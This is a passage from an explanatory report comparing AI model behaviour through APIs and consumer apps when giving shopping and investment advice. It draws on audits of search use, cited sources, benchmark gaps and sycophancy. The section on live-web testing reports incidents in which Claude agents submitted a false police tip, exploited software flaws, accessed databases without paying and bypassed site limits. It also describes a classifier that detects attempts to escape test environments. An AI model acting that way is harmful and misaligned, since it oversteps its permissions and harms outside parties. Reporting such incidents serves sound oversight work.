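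Wang and colleagues tried to reduce these effects by telling models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the user's data. This worked well against irrelevant personal remarks, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's comparison of GDP to crime statistics for a retired police officer. It did much less to restore the missing options. With both kinds of user data, the share of useful options that GPT-5.4 mini included rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, far below the 86.5% it included when it had no information about the user. An assistant could instead list the options it would give anyone, then explain which ones it would rule out for this user and why, so the user could correct a bad assumption.

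## Whether tests of a model alone predict the advice people get

Many of the experiments described so far used an API, which lets researchers choose the model and control most of what it receives. People who want advice usually use an app or a website. The company that runs it adds hidden instructions, a search provider, rules for when to search, a memory of the user, a way of presenting products and sources, and sometimes the ability to take actions. Each of these can change the advice even when the model stays the same.

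### What a company adds to its model

Companies place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Instructions to keep answers short may mean that a user looking for a phone hears about one phone instead of five. The instructions can also affect how often a model searches, as Amani and colleagues found when they swapped the system prompts of two OpenAI models.

The search provider determines which pages the model can read. When Jack and colleagues switched Claude from Anthropic's search tool to a different search engine, Claude still recommended most of the same leading brands but replaced many of the smaller ones.

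Kirsten and colleagues found in September 2025 that rules for when to search can matter even more. They compared four systems on questions about products, politics, science and other subjects. The table shows the average number of web pages each system consulted per question.

| System | When it searches | Pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a search tool | The model decides | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o Search | Always | 4.1 |
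| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model decides | 8.5 |
| Google AI Overviews | Google decides how many pages to use | 8.6 |

When search was optional, Gemini searched for more than 99.5% of the questions, while GPT-4o hardly ever searched except on products and recent government decisions. All four systems are now old. The two GPT-4o systems ran different versions of the model, so part of the gap between them may come from training.

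Consulting ten times as many pages did not proportionally increase the range of topics in the answers. Kirsten and colleagues listed the topics that came up in any system's answer to a question, then calculated the share each system covered. GPT-4o covered 71% when search was optional and 78% when it always searched. On questions that were trending on Google that day, it covered 51% and 72%. Advice on which phone to buy depends on current models and prices, so whether the model always searches probably matters more there than for a question about history.

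An assistant's memory of past conversations can lead it to give different advice to two users who type the same words. If a user shopping for a phone told the assistant last month that she was short of money, it may leave out more expensive phones without telling her. Researchers normally test with an empty account, which removes this effect.

Presentation can make the same list of products more or less persuasive. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT called some product the best in 73% of these answers, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%. A shopper might treat an answer that states a preference as a decision, and one that doesn't as a list to think about. The audit did not establish whether this style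 comes from training or from hidden instructions.

An assistant that can take actions can also turn a bad recommendation into a purchase, as the shopping agents did when they bought fake deals.

### The same questions on the website and through the API

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a team led from Maastricht University, tested directly whether an API gives the same answers the public sees. They put their 117 shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the OpenAI and Google APIs, and Google Search. They asked each question three times under each of these five conditions, making 1,755 requests in total, and got 1,536 answers. Most of the missing answers were Google's AI Overviews, which they could recover for only 134 of 351 searches.

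The researchers used the websites without logging in, from internet connections in the Netherlands, and opened a fresh browser profile each time. Their program sent the same question to each company's API within 0.3 seconds of the website's answer, so the web had little time to change between the two requests.

They then compared the domains, such as techradar.com, that the answers displayed as sources. The table gives the average overlap.

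| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website and website | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API and API | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Website and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

The first two rows are baselines from repeating the same requests. The value in the last row is half that in the first, whereas the two would be about equal if the API were a perfect substitute for the website. This is despite the repeated requests being about two hours apart and the paired website and API requests being nearly simultaneous. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs, the website and the API had no domain in common.

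The websites and APIs also displayed different kinds of sources. ChatGPT's website more often displayed technology magazines such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while its API more often displayed manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to display YouTube and 29 points more likely to display Reddit. Someone who used only the APIs to study promotion would therefore overestimate how often ChatGPT's users see manufacturers' pages and how often Gemini's users see forums and videos.

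ChatGPT's API is more informative in one respect, because it reports every page that the search returned as well as the few that the answer cites. On average, the search returned 37.4 pages and the answer cited 3.2, so an auditor who has only the citations misses more than 90% of the pages that could have influenced the answer. Gemini's API reports the sources connected to the answer but not the full search results, so researchers cannot make the same comparison for Gemini.

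The audit cannot establish why the websites and APIs differed. ChatGPT's website does not show logged-out visitors which model they are using. When the researchers asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they were using through the API, but they could not verify this. Gemini's website showed its default model, and they chose the same one for the API. They could set the user's location to Amsterdam in ChatGPT's API, but Gemini's has no such setting. Different model versions, locations or search systems could each explain part of the gap.

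A more important limit is that the comparison between websites and APIs covers the sources they cite but not the products they recommend. Two answers could cite different magazines and still name the same three phones. Similarly, when Kirsten and colleagues repeated their questions after two months, AI Overviews linked to mostly different pages (18% overlap) but covered about as many topics as before.

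Comparing the products would be harder because ChatGPT's own answers vary so much. Repeated answers on its website had an average product overlap of 0.178, which was not significantly different from the overlap between ChatGPT and AI Overviews. Even an API that imitated the website perfectly would score only about 0.178 against it. Without this baseline, a researcher would wrongly conclude from that score that the API was useless.

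The 117 questions were also short, with a median of eight words, and the researchers had removed very specific ones. The audit therefore covered general questions, such as a request for a good laptop, but did not test whether the website and the API respond in the same way when someone mentions a tremor, a budget and a weak signal.

### Lower scores on the website with search switched off

Apps and APIs differ in more than search. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026) compared the two while excluding search as far as possible. They tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (the tendency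 to tell users what they want to hear).

The researchers asked every question five times on the website and five times through the API. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and sent matching questions within seconds of each other. They switched off all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's website has no switch for web search, so they told the model not to use it.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than on the websites. All seven systems did better through the APIs, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Answers were also more consistent through the APIs, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites. Search is unlikely to have caused the gaps, because those for ChatGPT and Claude, which had no search tool, were similar to Gemini's.

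A gap of 3.4 points is similar to the difference between some model versions. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 4.6 points lower on the website than through the API. Sometimes the models' order also changed between the API and the website. On the test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

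The rankings changed most where the systems had similar scores. On a general knowledge test where every system scored about 92% to 96%, the correlation between the API and website rankings was only 0.11. On a harder test with scores from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. An API test can therefore reliably identify a much better model, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar models is better on the website.

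Of the nine benchmarks, the sycophancy test is closest to personal advice. It uses posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and pairs each post with a version in which right and wrong are reversed. A model that takes the writer's side in both versions is flattering the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher at avoiding this through the API than on the website, the largest gap in the study. If the same happened with investments, an app might endorse a risky plan that the model would have questioned in an API test. Nobody has checked this, and none of the nine benchmarks includes requests for product or portfolio recommendations.

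Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the websites by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions. These copies may have been incomplete or out of date. Consistency fell almost to the websites' level, but the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are higher than 3.4 because they count gaps in both directions as positive.) Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests.

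The cause is unknown. The companies may run slightly different versions of a model in the two places, and they rarely reveal exactly which version produced an answer on a website. The researchers also used only one type of subscription per company, and other subscribers might get better or worse versions.

### Why a fixed correction would not work

An earlier test of ChatGPT suggests that researchers can't adjust API results to account for the difference from apps, because that difference isn't always the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, half on ChatGPT's website and half through API versions that OpenAI provides for studying the website's behaviour. Two research assistants graded every reply for flattery, encouragement of false beliefs and other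 behaviours.

With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website. With GPT-5, it was more intense on the website, but the difference was smaller. An API test would have correctly identified GPT-5 as the safer model but exaggerated its advantage. When the researchers retested the same API version two months later, it behaved in the opposite way, although its name had not changed. The sample was small and the graders agreed only moderately, but these reversals are enough reason not to apply one correction to every model.

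Adding web access can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with current facts. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five mostly small models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Retrieval made factual answers more accurate, but it also made answers more biased and the models less likely to refuse requests they should refuse. Telling the models to consider safety restored some of the refusals but did not solve the problem. The study did not cover shopping or investment, and newer models may be more robust. Still, a bank that tests a model for bias should repeat the test after connecting the model to the web.

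### Why researchers still test models alone

A test through an API can isolate a cause. Chu and Hou controlled every rating, price and description on the list, so they could show that models favour famous skincare brands. On a shopping website, a famous brand usually also has more reviews, more advertising and a better position on the page, and an auditor could not have told whether the brand's fame or one of these other advantages determined the answer.

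API tests are also easier to repeat. A researcher can name a dated version of a model and save the exact request so that others can run it again. Without search, changes to the web don't affect the result. Companies can change an assistant's website at any time without announcing it, and the pages the assistant retrieves also change. In the comparison by Kirsten and colleagues, even ordinary Google results overlapped by only 45% with those from two months earlier.

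Testing through websites is also slow. Wang and colleagues asked no more than 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and triggering their defences against bots. To make the work feasible, they cut six of their benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858. The shopping experiment outlined earlier needs 10,000 answers, which should all come from the same day, but collecting them at Wang and colleagues' rate would take more than eight days. A website's terms of service may also forbid automated questions.

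An experiment run through an API can still be valid when the app behaves differently, because many experiments compare two conditions that both use the API. In Ross and Lo's study, search raised the overlap between GPT-5.4's portfolios from 0.36 to 0.43. Suppose an app's hidden instructions made all portfolios more alike, so the overlap was 0.50 without search and 0.57 with it. The API results would then be wrong about the level of overlap for the app but right about the effect of search, an increase of 0.07.

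The effect could also disappear in an app. If the app's instructions told the model to recommend the same three index funds to nearly everybody, the overlap might be 0.90 with or without search. If the model rarely searched, few users would experience the effect. An experiment through an API can show that search is able to make advice more alike, but measuring how often this happens requires testing the app.

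Researchers can combine some of the advantages of testing a model alone and testing it with live search by giving it the same saved web pages in every run. The model then has to deal with real reviews and advertising. This method cannot show which pages a live search would have found, or how quickly a new promotional campaign would affect the answers.

### The risks of testing on the live web

Testing an assistant on the live web can affect people who never agreed to take part. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form to say it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI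 submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed this and other incidents on 9 October. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension covers all of these evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

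Some of the incidents began as searches for information. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) describes agents that had to find things online and exploited software flaws or got into databases without paying. Сизов also reports that Anthropic considers its current alignment training insufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Tests without the web would probably not have revealed these problems, because the model would have had no websites to misuse.

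The suspension protects outside websites, but while it lasts, Anthropic's internal tests run without the live web that Claude can search for its users. An offline test cannot detect a new network of paid reviews, a fake shop that opened last week or a change in how a search engine ranks pages.

Testing advice should be less dangerous than testing an agent that can do anything on a website, because the assistant has to read pages but does not need to fill in forms, log in or pay. Researchers could give it a search tool that only returns text, and test purchases in a mock shop like the one Allouah and colleagues built. Monitoring can add protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a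 person.

Tests that give a model read-only tools cannot show what an agent would do at a real checkout, for instance when a shop adds insurance to the basket or the price rises at the last step.

### What an adequate test would record

Anyone testing the advice people get should first record the app or API, the subscription, the model name if the company gives one, the date, the country, the language and the memory settings. Żatuchin's results for accounting software show why the language matters.

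Researchers should record the search setting and, if search was optional, which answers used it. Otherwise, a study might report that search has no effect when the model didn't search. Wang and colleagues were able to switch the tools off on the ChatGPT and Claude websites, so researchers can compare advice with and without search there. On Gemini's website, they can only ask the model not to search and then check whether it searched.

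The next step is to check the queries, which show whether the user's needs reached the search engine. If a woman's tremor is missing from the query, the detail was lost before any page could influence the answer. If the query includes the tremor and she still gets the same phone recommendations as everybody else, the fault lies in the search results or in how the model used them. Websites often hide the queries, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recovered some search activity from the data sent between the website and the browser.

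Researchers should keep separate lists of the pages the search returned, the pages the model opened and the pages it cited, as far as the system reveals them. They should also save each page's text, because it may change the next day. With those copies, they can give the same pages to another model, or remove one promotional article and see whether the recommendation changes.

The number of reruns depends on how rare a recommendation the researchers want to detect. If a product appears in a share q of answers and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all n runs is:

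P(missed) = (1 − q)ⁿ

A phone that appears in 30% of answers has a 34% chance of not appearing in three runs, but only a 3% chance in ten. For a phone that appears in 10% of answers, it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Sources also vary from run to run. In the Maastricht-led audit, ChatGPT's website displayed an average of 2.65 different domains per question after one request and 5.56 after three, so more requests would probably have revealed more domains.

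The users should differ in details that should affect the advice, such as budget, health, debts and when they will need their money, and in details that should not, such as surname. The test should be repeated several times for each user, as in the shopping experiment. Advisers who don't know which answers used search can then judge whether the differences in advice suit the users.

Researchers could still do most of this work through an API if they check a sample of the requests against the website. They would send perhaps 50 requests to both, ten times each, and compare the recommended products. If API and website answers to the same request overlapped about as much as two website answers do, the API would be a reasonable substitute for that website at that time. Researchers should also check that search changes the advice by a similar amount in both, since the API could match the website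 with search on but differ with search off.

Outside researchers would find it hard to trace the cause of any remaining difference. Wang and colleagues point out that neither method lets researchers inspect what happens between the user's message and the reply, such as which model the company selects, what its search retrieves and how it edits the answer. A company could change one of these at a time and measure the effect. European law may give outsiders more access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. OpenAI must now submit ChatGPT to independent audits and give researchers access to data, and its obligations cover risks to people who shop online.
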